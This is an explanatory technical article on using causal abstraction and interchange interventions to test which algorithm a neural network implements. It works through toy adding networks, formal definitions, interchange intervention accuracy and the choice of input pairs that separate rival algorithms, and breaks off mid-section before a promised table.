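# Testing which algorithm a neural network implements with causal abstraction

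## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory about when a simple causal description of a system correctly simplifies a more detailed one. Researchers use it to test whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm. They propose an algorithm, specify which parts of the network would hold its intermediate results, change those parts, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running that algorithm. The test is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computation inside it.

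A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products, usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and sends the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, but nobody chooses the steps in between. Anyone can list every multiplication the trained network performs, but the list barely helps anyone understand how the network solves its task. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a transparent algorithm is a faithful account of such a system, meaning that it describes the computation the network performs and not only its outputs.

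### Why correct outputs do not settle the question

Suppose a network takes three digits, x, y and z, and always returns their correct sum. The Stanford AI Lab uses a network of this kind to introduce causal abstraction on its blog, because perfect performance doesn't show how the network adds. It might add x and y first and then add z, or it might start with y and z, or with x and z. It might also add all three in one step, or look up the answer in a table with an entry for each combination. All of these procedures give the same outputs, so a tester could run all 1,000 combinations (ten digits in each of three places) and still not know which procedure the network uses.

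In real tasks, no test set covers every input, so two procedures can agree on the whole test set and still give different outputs on the first unusual input after deployment. The Stanford AI Lab points to work from 2022 in which networks had perfect accuracy on their task, but their internal states sometimes failed to behave like the variables of the algorithm the researchers had in mind.

### Reading a value out of the network

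The next step is to examine the network's activations. The activations of one layer form a vector called the hidden state. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and each token position has its own hidden state at each layer. A probe is a classifier trained to read some variable from hidden states. If a probe can recover x + y from the hidden state on examples it has not seen, the hidden state contains that information, but this does not show that the network adds x and y first.

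*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network, here called Network A, that shows why this step fails. It has three hidden neurons, where the first computes x + y, the second computes x + y + z, and the third holds z. The output neuron copies the second hidden neuron and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first neuron reads x + y perfectly because the neuron's activation is that sum. But nothing downstream uses the neuron, so deleting it changes none of the network's answers.

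Network B differs from Network A only in its output weights, which make the output neuron add the first and third hidden neurons and ignore the second. Both networks give the right answer on all 1,000 inputs, and their hidden states are identical on every input, so neither a test of outputs nor a probe on the hidden layer, however elaborate, can tell them apart. Yet B gets its answer by adding x and y and then adding z, while A doesn't use x + y.

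The difference is in what would happen to the output if the first neuron held another value, and finding that out requires changing the neuron's value.

### Causal models and interventions

Causal abstraction treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes it from the others. The algorithm "add x and y, then add z" becomes a causal model with input variables x, y and z, an intermediate variable P with the rule P = x + y, and an output variable O with the rule O = P + z. In the network's causal model, the variables are neurons, their values are real numbers, and the weights determine the rules.

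An intervention replaces the rule that computes a variable with a fixed value and leaves all the other rules unchanged. If a researcher sets P to 9, then P is 9 whatever x and y are, and O becomes 9 + z. This is different from picking new inputs that add up to 9, because x and y keep their original values, and their effects that don't pass through P stay the same.

Researchers can measure and set every variable in a neural network with perfect precision, as Geiger and colleagues point out. Scientists who study brains or economies can rarely do this cleanly. Researchers who make a claim about a network's structure therefore have little excuse for leaving it untested.

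### Swapping a value from one input to another

An interchange intervention sets one internal variable of a model to the value it takes when the same model runs on a second input. The researcher runs the model on this second input, called the source input, and records the variable's value. The researcher then runs the model on the original input, called the base input, with the variable set to the recorded value.

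The algorithm computes P = 3 and O = 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and P = 9 and O = 15 on the source input (4, 5, 6). If we run it on the base input but set P to 9, z is still 3, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. This output is useful as evidence because neither input produces it by itself.

The researcher then makes the matching change in the network. They choose a site, specified by a layer, a part of the hidden state and, if the network has token positions, one of those positions. They hypothesize that this site encodes P. To test this, they run the network on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activation at the site. They then run the network on (1, 2, 3), replace the activation at the site with the copy, and let the later layers compute the output. If the output is 12, the network and the algorithm agree on this pair of inputs. The table gives the result for each hidden neuron of Networks A and B.

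| Hidden neuron | Value on the base | Value on the source | Output of A after the swap | Output of B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 6 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| z | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The first swap distinguishes the two networks, which no probe could do. B outputs 12 when its first neuron receives the source value, as the algorithm predicts for P. The same swap leaves A's output at 6. Swapping A's second neuron changes the output to 15, the full answer to the source input. No choice of whole hidden neurons in A gives 12, because any group that contains the second neuron gives 15 and any group without it gives 6.

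One successful swap is weak evidence, though, and this pair of inputs can't distinguish x + y from the other two pairwise sums. Each source digit is 3 larger than the matching base digit, so swapping any two of them adds 6. The result is 12 whether the neuron holds x + y (9 + 3), y + z (11 + 1) or x + z (10 + 2). The Stanford AI Lab's example uses the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), which does distinguish them: a neuron that holds x + y gives 14, one that holds y + z gives 12, and one that holds x + z gives 13. To establish the claim for a given site, the two outputs must match for every choice of base and source, which in this toy case means a million ordered pairs.

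The contrast with probing also appears in a network that was not built by hand. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT on artificial sentence pairs full of quantifiers and negations. The task was to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither, and BERT got 88.5 percent of the test examples right. One intermediate variable in their proposed algorithm was the logical relation between the two object phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea". Probes found this relation at nearly all of the locations examined, even after the researchers corrected for how much a probe can learn by itself by subtracting its accuracy on a control task with random labels. Interchange interventions found only a few locations where the information affected the output as the algorithm predicted. Even there, BERT matched the algorithm on only some of the examples, so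 the experiment is better evidence about probes than about how BERT reasons.

Probes are still useful. A large network has far too many possible sites to test one by one, and the Stanford AI Lab describes using probes to guess which ones are worth intervening on.

Some causal measurements are less informative than a swap. Integrated gradients, for example, is an attribution method with a causal interpretation that scores how much each neuron contributes to an output. Suppose a network adds four numbers, using one hidden neuron for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both neurons hold 7, and Geiger and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives both a score of 7. A swap can show that the neurons compute different sums. With (1, 1, 5, 2) as the source input, replacing the first neuron's value changes the output from 14 to 9, while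 replacing the second neuron's value leaves it at 14.

### The formal definition

The formal theory began outside neural network research, with the question of when two causal models of the same system, at different levels of detail, are consistent with each other. Rubenstein and colleagues gave a mathematical answer in 2017. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) recounts the case that motivated them. Experiments on total cholesterol seemed to show that raising it both increased and decreased the risk of heart disease. The results conflicted because total cholesterol combines two kinds, HDL and LDL, which affect the heart differently. Raising total cholesterol can therefore mean several different interventions with different results, and a model that treats total cholesterol as one variable cannot predict which result will follow.

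Lumping variables together can also work. Beckers and Halpern developed the theory in 2019 through a series of increasingly strict definitions, the strictest of which they called constructive abstraction. Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate one of their examples in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. A campaign runs advertisements, and 99 people then vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for each voter and one for the total number of yes votes. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33, keeps only the number of yes votes in each group, and records whether the petition passes, which takes more than 49 votes. Setting the first group's count to 20 can be done in many ways in the detailed model, one for each choice of 20 voters out of 33, and they all lead to the same result for the petition. The coarse model therefore gets every intervention right even though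 it loses detail. If one voter's ballot counted double, it would matter which 20 voted yes, and the coarse model would fail for the same reason that total cholesterol does.

Constructive abstraction makes this exact. Call the network L, for the low-level model, and the algorithm H, for the high-level one. In the version that Geiger and colleagues give in the general theory, a claim that H abstracts L has to come with an alignment, which has two parts:

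- Each variable of the algorithm gets its own non-empty group of neurons. No neuron belongs to two groups. Neurons that belong to no variable go into a remainder that the alignment ignores.
- Each variable also gets a map, which turns the activations of its group into a value of the variable. The map may be undefined for some activations, but every value of the variable must correspond to at least one pattern of activations.

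Together, the maps translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm, a translation written τ. They also translate interventions, written ω. If an intervention i fixes a group of neurons at activations that mean "P is 9", then ω(i) sets P to 9. Some interventions on the network have no counterpart in the algorithm. Suppose a network stored x + y twice, in two neurons that each supplied half of it to the output. Changing only one of them in the worked example would make the network output 9, halfway between 6 and 12. That result would be no use for testing P, because one neuron would mean "P is 9" and the other "P is 3".

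The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, under the given alignment, if the following equation holds for every intervention i that has a counterpart:

τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i))

"Solve" stands for the values that all of a model's variables take under the intervention. Mathematicians call this a commuting condition because two routes from the same starting point must lead to the same result. On the first route, the researcher intervenes in the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state into the terms of the algorithm. On the second, the researcher translates the intervention first, applies it to the algorithm, and runs the algorithm.

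This is a strict requirement, and one counterexample is enough to show that a network doesn't meet it. Feeding in an ordinary input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the network must at least behave correctly on the task. The equation also covers every variable, so a network could give the right output and still fail because some other intermediate variable took the wrong value.

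Network B passes. Geiger and colleagues add an intermediate variable w, a copy of z, to the algorithm so that z has a place in the hidden layer. In B, the first hidden neuron is then assigned to P and the third to w. The second goes into the remainder and does not affect the output because its output weight is zero. The third row of the table tests w. The algorithm predicts 3 + 6 = 9, and B gives 9.

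The definition puts few constraints on the network's wiring. In a fully connected network, the neurons that hold P will usually receive signals from z as well, and their activations may correlate with z. The network can still implement the algorithm, in which P does not depend on z. If the abstraction holds, any trace of z in those neurons plays no causal role there, so a densely connected network can have a very sparse algorithm as its abstraction. Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter notion, which requires the two models to match rule by rule and not just in how they respond to interventions, though they leave open how often typical examples would meet it. The definition also doesn't limit how complicated the maps may be, and critics have since called it too weak for that reason.

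### The condition that researchers test in practice

Geiger, Richardson and Potts applied these ideas to neural networks in 2020 by swapping internal vectors between inputs to find out how a language model handled negation and entailment between words. The 2021 paper connected these swaps to Beckers and Halpern's definition. The general theory followed in 2023, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025. It extends the definition to variables that a network spreads over overlapping sets of neurons. This matters because researchers studying trained networks often have to learn which subspace of the hidden state holds a variable.

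The move to neural networks changed what people test. The full definition covers every intervention that the maps can translate, and a neuron can take any real value. If we set the first neuron of Network B to −40, the network adds −40 to z. But no two digits sum to −40, so the algorithm makes no prediction to compare with this result.

Interchange interventions avoid the problem by using only values that some real input produces. They also determine the maps. Under the procedure that Geiger and colleagues define, the researcher chooses the groups of neurons and specifies how the network's inputs correspond to the algorithm's inputs. The activations that an input produces in the group for P then stand for the value of P that the algorithm computes on the same input, and activations that no input produces are assigned no value.

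The hypothesis can fail before we swap any activations. Suppose the neuron for P cannot rise above 10. Inputs with x + y = 12 and inputs with x + y = 15 then produce the same activation. No map can assign both 12 and 15 to that activation, so the hypothesis fails for this alignment.

Lorenz and Tull call the resulting condition interchange abstraction. They show that it is the requirement in the full definition, restricted to values that the network itself produces when it runs on some input. It is weaker because it does not cover any other values. It can still involve several source inputs at once, with P coming from one and w from another.

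Even a small task requires many swaps. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two verdicts. With three possible shapes in each of four places, there are 81 inputs. Testing either verdict alone therefore takes 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, and replacing both verdicts from separate sources takes 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441. The researchers built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, assigned four neurons of its first hidden layer to each verdict, and verified by computer that the equation holds for every combination. The example illustrates full agreement, but it isn't evidence about trained networks because this network was designed to pass.

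The restriction to real values applies to each group of neurons separately, so a swap can still create a hidden state that no input would produce. After the first swap in the table, Network B's hidden state is (9, 6, 3). No digits give that combination, because in a normal run the second neuron always equals the sum of the other two. The mismatch is harmless here because B ignores its second neuron. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which mismatches are harmless. A strange output after a swap could mean that the proposed algorithm is wrong, or that the later layers received a state unlike any that occurred in training.

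Testing every pair of inputs is impractical for language because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. For the BERT experiment, Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples, which already made a million ordered pairs for each site. They did not expect the equation to hold for every pair, and it did not. Later work usually reports interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. That share depends on which inputs are sampled. Three different algorithms would get the same score on a sample made up of pairs like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6).

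## Stating rival algorithms and choosing inputs that separate them

A score for one algorithm means little unless we know how its rivals would score on the same inputs. Before intervening in the network, researchers therefore write each candidate algorithm as a causal model, calculate what each model predicts for a given swap, and choose swaps for which the predictions differ.

### Turning a guess into a causal model

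The guess that a network "adds the first two numbers first" is too vague to test until a researcher writes it as a causal model, here P = x + y and O = P + z, with P ranging from 0 to 18. The researcher then runs this model on ordinary inputs and checks its outputs against the right answers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), a critique of causal abstraction, defines a causal model as representing a task only if its output without any intervention is the task's correct answer.

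Every serious rival meets that condition, so the rivals differ only in their intermediate variables. Each intermediate variable adds a claim that may be false, and when a model with several fails, researchers may not know which claim was wrong. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses one intermediate variable per model. Such a model leaves open how the network computes P and what else it stores, which researchers can test separately.

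Anyone who writes a hypothesis also has to choose how much detail each variable carries. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment between a network and an algorithm amounts to dropping some variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one value. Writing a hypothesis therefore involves choosing which variables to drop and which variables and values to merge.

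A model can mislead if its variables distinguish values that have the same effect. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at any shade of red. A model with the variable "crimson or not" wrongly suggests that the bird would ignore a scarlet target, so "red or not" is the better variable.

Merging too many values is worse, because the model then makes wrong predictions. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. Its first hidden neuron holds the first number minus the second, or zero if that is negative. The second holds the reverse difference, also with a minimum of zero, and the third holds the sum. The output is half the total of all three. Geiger and colleagues merge the first two neurons into one yes-or-no variable, whether the first number is at least as large as the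 second, and the resulting algorithm returns the number that variable selects. They present this algorithm as an abstraction of the network, and it gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

A swap shows that the network doesn't choose which number to return using a yes-or-no variable for whether the first number is larger. Suppose the base is (5, 3), the source is (2, 10), and the first two neurons are copied from the source. They now hold 0 and 8, the third neuron still holds 5 + 3 = 8, and the network returns (0 + 8 + 8) / 2 = 8. In the yes-or-no algorithm, the same swap changes the variable to "no", so the algorithm returns the second base number, 3. The variable doesn't record the size of the gap between the numbers, which the network uses. An algorithm that stores the gap as P and returns half of (first number + second number + P) gives 8, and it matches the network on every such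 swap.

### The model that passes trivially

The least detailed model has no intermediate variables. Geiger and colleagues note that two variables, one for the input and one for the output, are enough to describe any behaviour. This model passes whenever the network gives the right answers, so testing it adds nothing to an ordinary accuracy test.

Adding a variable doesn't necessarily help. Pîslar and colleagues consider the model P = x + y + z and O = P, in which P is already the answer. This model predicts that a swap will always produce the correct answer to the source input. If the site is the entire hidden layer, the later layers receive exactly what they would on the source input, so they produce the source's answer. In the worked example, Network B outputs 15 when we replace all three of its hidden neurons, and so would any other network that adds correctly. Pîslar and colleagues call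 this the trivial model because it is perfectly accurate but leaves the network a black box. A pass at a small site does show that the finished answer is there, but not how the network computed it.

Making a model more elaborate does not help if researchers compare only its outputs with the network's. LIME, an explanation method, fits a simple model such as a decision tree to a network's behaviour on inputs near a chosen one. Geiger and colleagues treat LIME's measure of fit as a test of the two-variable model, however many branches the tree has. LIME would give Networks A and B the same explanation.

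### Listing the rivals for a three-number sum

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 until it made no mistakes. At a given layer, the network might have added nothing yet, added one of the three possible pairs, or finished the sum. They wrote seven models to test these possibilities: one for each separate number, one for each pair, and one for the full sum.

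The table lists the seven models and their predictions for the base input (1, 2, 3) and three source inputs. P comes from the source, and any other digit in the rule comes from the base.

| What P holds | Rule for the output | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | P + y + z | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| y | x + P + z | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| z | x + y + P | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| x + y | P + z | 12 | 12 | 9 |
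| y + z | x + P | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| x + z | y + P | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| x + y + z | P | 15 | 16 | 13 |

The models are rival accounts of a single site, since a network could hold x, y and z at three separate sites in an early layer and x + y in a later one. In GPT-2, the change from the first state to the second was gradual.

No such list is complete. Pîslar and colleagues concede that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because one can always add steps that do nothing. An algorithm that also computes x times y and ignores the result is hardly worth testing, but other omissions matter more. For example, none of the seven models covers a network that keeps the tens and the units of x + y at different sites.

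### Choosing pairs on which the rivals disagree

Each prediction in the table equals the base answer, 6, plus the total change in the digits that P contains. The source (4, 5, 6) raises every digit by 3, so the prediction is 12 for all three pairwise sums and 9 for all three single digits.

Changing the last source digit to 7 makes the rises 3, 3 and 4. Now x + y gives 12 and y + z gives 13, but x + z also gives 13. With the source (2, 4, 7), the digits rise by 1, 2 and 4. No two different selections from those numbers have the same total, so all seven predictions differ from one another and from 6, the answer if the site has no effect.

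x + y and y + z make different predictions whenever x and z change by different amounts from base to source. x and z change by the same amount in 67,000 of the million ordered pairs of three-digit inputs, or 6.7 percent. Random sampling would therefore separate these two rivals well, but a single pair can fail to. To illustrate their method, Pîslar and colleagues use the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7), in which x and z both fall by 1. Both rivals predict 20 (the paper has 19, because it adds 3 and 9 to get 11).

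Ties are far more common when a task has few possible answers. In a second task from the same study, GPT-2 has to evaluate expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". The "not" before the brackets, the one before X and the one before Y are each optional, and the connective is "and" or "or". X and Y can each be true or false, so there are 64 inputs. One algorithm evaluates the bracket and applies the outer "not" last. The other first uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside the brackets, which turns the example into "X or not Y".

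Suppose a network follows the first algorithm, and a site holds the value of the first term inside the bracket. Under the rival algorithm, the site holds that term's value after the outer "not" is moved inside the bracket. The two algorithms can predict different outputs after a swap only if exactly one of the two inputs has an outer "not". Even then, they predict the same output whenever the second term determines the result by itself, as "false" does in an "and". Their predictions therefore differ on only 1,024 of the 4,096 ordered pairs of inputs. The rival would match the network in 75 percent of swaps on the full set, but in none on those 1,024 pairs.

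Researchers should first work out what each rival algorithm predicts for every pair of inputs, then score two rivals only on the pairs where their predictions differ. They should also report the number of these pairs, because a perfect score on a dozen is much weaker evidence than a perfect score on a thousand. When a task has many possible outputs, both rivals may score close to zero on these pairs, which suggests that the right algorithm is not among the rivals being considered.

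The same rule works for language. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models look up facts from a list in the prompt. In their base input, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They wrote three rival causal models, each with one intermediate variable:

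- In the positional model, the variable is the place in the list of the person asked about. Ann comes second in the source, and the second person in the base is Joe, so the prediction after a swap is "jam".
- In the lexical model, the variable is the name in the question. Ann loves ale in the base, so the prediction is "ale".
- In the reflexive model, the variable is a pointer to the answer itself. The source answer is "pie", which also appears in the base, so the prediction is "pie".

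If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea". One pair of inputs therefore gives a different output for each possibility.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out a remaining ambiguity. The reflexive and trivial models both predict the correct answer to the source input. If the swapped hidden state already contained the finished answer, the output would also be "pie", so they needed a further experiment to rule this out. Testing the extra rivals was useful because earlier support for the positional model was strongest for lists of two or three groups. In lists of 20, it accounted for only about 20 percent of one network's behaviour in the middle positions.

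### Other choices that affect the score

Researchers often restrict the test to inputs that the network answers correctly, because an algorithm that is always right cannot match a network that gets the base input wrong before any swap. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) advise that a network should generally perform well on both the task and the source inputs. Llama-3.1 8B got 96 percent of their additions right, but GPT-2 small, without extra training, got practically none right, so it would make little sense to ask which correct addition algorithm GPT-2 small was using.

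Keeping only pairs in which the network gets both inputs right narrows the claim. If a network is right 88.5 percent of the time, as BERT was in the entailment experiment, only about 78 percent of random pairs qualify. The discarded mistakes might also have been the best evidence of a shortcut. The filter made little difference in at least one case. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes a method that learns which part of a hidden state to swap, and removing the correctness filter from its training lowered its score on a Gemma model from 90.24 to 89.34.

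The predicted outputs also need balancing. If we swap the verdict on the first pair in Geiger and colleagues' shape-matching task for every combination of base and source, the algorithm predicts "true" in 3,645 of the 6,561 cases. If the swap broke the network so that it always answered "true", the network would score 55.6 percent. A site with no effect on the output would get the same score, because the swap leaves the predicted answer unchanged equally often. Choosing equal numbers of base-source pairs for each combination of original and predicted answer lowers both scores to 50 percent, which is easier to recognise as chance.

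Two variables that always change together are also a problem. If z equals x in every example, then x + y always equals y + z, and no amount of such data will separate them. Multiple-choice questions have this problem because the letter B normally labels the second option, so a network could be tracking either the letter or the position. For these questions, Mueller and colleagues supply source inputs that change the answer letters or the order of the answers to separate letter from position.

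They also warn that the choice of source inputs largely defines the task. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the network should complete with "Mary". If the source replaces a name with a random one, the test becomes whether the network can choose the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, an algorithm is by definition an abstraction of the network relative to a particular dataset of input pairs. Two rival algorithms would therefore both qualify on a dataset with no pairs that separate them.

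Many methods learn where to intervene from training pairs, so researchers should compute the final score on inputs the method hasn't used. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set. For the sentences about Mary and John, it contains names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set. They also phrase each arithmetic problem in six ways, which protects against a result that depends on one wording. To show that the result carries over to a new wording, they would need to test on one left out of training.

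A new pair can be made of inputs that already appeared in training. Pîslar and colleagues trained on 256,000 pairs from a task with 1,000 possible inputs, so each input appeared about 512 times on average. For the true-or-false task, they used 4,096 training pairs, which equals the number of possible ordered pairs. Reusing inputs this way is reasonable when the claim covers only inputs that researchers can list in full, but it would make for a weak test on ordinary language.

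### Where candidate algorithms come from

So far, researchers have mostly proposed candidate algorithms by hand. For small tasks, they write down the procedures that come to mind, as Pîslar and colleagues did for sums and logic. Others reuse earlier work, as *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) does with causal models that previous studies had proposed and verified.

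The network's architecture can suggest candidates too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' reflexive model makes sense because these language models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state at "Tim" cannot contain "tea" because "tea" comes later. The network therefore cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name that has "tea" stored with it. An earlier step must provide a pointer to "Tim", and the reflexive model describes that pointer.

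Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, object that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test. Researchers propose a few by hand from a vast space of possibilities, so a pass shows only that an algorithm did better than the rivals on the list. When Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations of very small networks, more than one algorithm passed. A failure depends much less on the list, because adding rivals doesn't correct an algorithm's wrong predictions at a site.

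Several projects from 2026 have started to automate the proposal of candidate algorithms, though each covers only part of the problem. The most direct approach derives a candidate from the trained weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does this by translating a transformer into RASP, a programming language designed to express what transformers compute. The translation preserves the network's behaviour exactly under a simplifying assumption about one component. Causal interventions are then used to remove parts of the program that the behaviour doesn't need, which often leaves a program short enough to read. The paper studies small models trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, so it is unclear how far the method extends to large ones.

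*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies a similar idea to single attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. It searches for code that reproduces a head's attention pattern, then runs the network with the code in place of the head. Code could replace a substantial fraction of heads without changing the network's behaviour much. The search yields candidate algorithms for individual heads, but someone still has to work out which algorithm the heads carry out together.

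Another option is to do without a list of rival algorithms. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm for learning causal structure can recover an abstraction from the detailed system. The proof assumes that the system's causal graph has a low-rank structure, meaning roughly that many of its low-level variables play similar roles. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* also needs neither a ready-made algorithm nor hand-picked input pairs. On one benchmark, it matched or beat distributed alignment search, a standard method that requires both, in all but two comparisons. On a second benchmark, RAVEL, it did worse in every comparison.

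Language models can also propose hypotheses. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) is told to suggest two to five explanations after each new result and to confirm or falsify its causal claims with patching, a family of methods that includes interchange interventions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) requires every validation experiment to include at least one causal intervention. An interchange intervention meets that requirement, but so does disabling a component, which shows that the component matters but not what value it holds. InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), runs a full cycle of proposing and testing explanations, but only for single features. The paper leaves how features work together in a circuit to future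 research.

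## Swapping internal states and scoring the result

Researchers start with an algorithm, a site in the network, and a set of input pairs, each with a base input and a source input. For each pair, they run the network on the source input and save the activations at the site. They then run it on the base input, replace the activations at the site with the saved ones, let the later layers finish, and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction.

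In a language model, the site is usually at one token position, and later layers can carry the swapped-in values to other positions. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so researchers normally compare the most probable token with the algorithm's answer. Some papers call the swap activation patching or causal tracing, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, but both names have other uses.

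In *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger goes through the steps on the shape-matching task with a hand-built network. The base input is BBCD, where only the first pair matches, so the right answer is "false". The source input is ABCC, where only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false". If the algorithm takes its verdict on the first pair from the source and keeps the base's verdict on the second, both verdicts are "no match", and it outputs "true" because they agree.

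The network represents each object by two numbers. The values of its first four hidden neurons add up to the distance u between the first two objects, and those of the other four add up to the distance v between the last two. The later layers output "false" if |u − v| is greater than 0.999999 × (u + v), which in practice happens only when exactly one of the distances is zero. On BBCD, u is 0. If v is 2, then |u − v| is 2, which is greater than 1.999998, so the network outputs "false". If A and B are 1 apart, copying the values of the first four neurons from the source changes u to 1. Then |u − v| is 1, which is less than 2.999997, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

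The swap copied a distance, whereas the algorithm's variable is only a yes-or-no value. This difference doesn't affect the result because the later layers respond, in effect, only to whether the distance is zero. The yes-or-no variable failed in the network that returns the larger of two numbers because the size of the gap did affect that network's output.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

For a base input b and a source input s, let N(b, s) be the network's output after the swap and A(b, s) the algorithm's. Over n pairs, interchange intervention accuracy is

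IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and Geiger and colleagues note that IIA then reduces to ordinary accuracy.

IIA counts only exact matches. If the algorithm predicts 12, outputs of 11 and 500 both count as failures. In a language model, a swap can also cut the probability of the top answer from 95 to 55 percent without affecting IIA. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat IIA as one member of a family of scores. To define a score, researchers choose a measure of how similar two results are, a distribution of interventions to sample from, and a way to summarise the results. Beckers and colleagues, for example, proposed using the largest error instead of the average, so a single bad swap produces a bad score.

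### Several variables and several sources

An algorithm with k intermediate variables allows up to k sources, one for each variable. The sites must not overlap. In Network B, researchers could take x + y from the source (4, 5, 6) and z from a second source, (7, 8, 2). The algorithm predicts 9 + 2 = 11, and B outputs 11. The formula for IIA stays the same, except that N and A now depend on b and on all the sources.

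The base input does not affect this result, because the swap replaces everything in the hidden layer that B's output neuron uses. Single-variable swaps are therefore still needed to show that a source value combines correctly with the values kept from the base input.

Testing single swaps isn't sufficient either. Suppose a network stores the same value in five neurons and outputs the majority value. Changing one neuron never changes the output, because the other four still form a majority. An algorithm that assigns these neurons the wrong roles can therefore pass, as long as single swaps don't change its output either. In a comparison of tests posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, Erik Jenner and colleagues constructed a wrong explanation of a five-node majority vote that passes every single swap but fails when several nodes are changed together.

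### Whole hidden states and chosen neurons

The simplest site to swap is the whole hidden state at one layer and token position. Geiger and colleagues tested BERT this way. Researchers don't have to guess which neurons matter, but the swap copies over everything the network has stored there about the source input.

Swapping states at either end of a network gives a trivial result. A swap at the input layer, at the position of the digit x, just changes x from 1 to 4. A swap in the last layer, at the position that produces the answer, just copies the source's answer. Somewhere between these layers, the hidden state may hold the variable the researchers are looking for, but it may also hold several others.

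Network C has three hidden neurons that hold x, y and z separately, and an output neuron that adds them. If the site is the first two neurons, the swap with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which matches the prediction for P = x + y. The result matches the prediction for every other pair too, so the site scores 100 percent even though the network adds all three digits in one step and no neuron holds x + y.

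The formal definition allows this, since a map can translate the activations (4, 5) into "P is 9". The score shows that the site contains enough to determine x + y and that the output depends on it in the right way, but not that the network has already done the addition. Researchers can check this by swapping part of the site. Copying only C's first neuron gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the prediction for a site that holds x alone. In Network B, the site is a single neuron that holds the sum, so no part of it carries x by itself.

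Swapping chosen neurons therefore says more about what a site contains, but it works only if the network gives each variable neurons of its own. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they help to represent several things at once. Take a Network D with two hidden neurons:

- first neuron = 2(x + y) − z
- second neuron = (x + y) + 2z
- output = (first neuron + 3 × second neuron) / 5

The output is always x + y + z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the two neurons hold 3 and 9, and on the source input (4, 5, 6), they hold 12 and 21. Swapping the first neuron gives 7.8, swapping the second gives 13.2, and swapping both gives 15, so none of the swaps gives 12.

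Yet D does represent x + y separately from z. Raising x + y from 3 to 9 while z stays at 3 would raise the first neuron by 12 and the second by 6, bringing both to 15, and the output would be (15 + 45) / 5 = 12. The variable x + y lies along a direction that combines the two neurons, so a search restricted to whole neurons can't find it.

### What a site with no effect scores

A site can have a high IIA even if it has no effect on the network's output. Suppose the network answers every base input correctly, and researchers test 100 pairs in which the algorithm predicts that the swap will leave the answer unchanged in 60 and change it in 40. If the site has no effect, the network repeats its original answer every time. It matches the algorithm on only the 60 pairs, so the IIA is 60 percent.

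Scoring the 40 pairs separately fixes this, and the site gets 0 percent on them. The table shows how four sites would score on a task with two possible answers.

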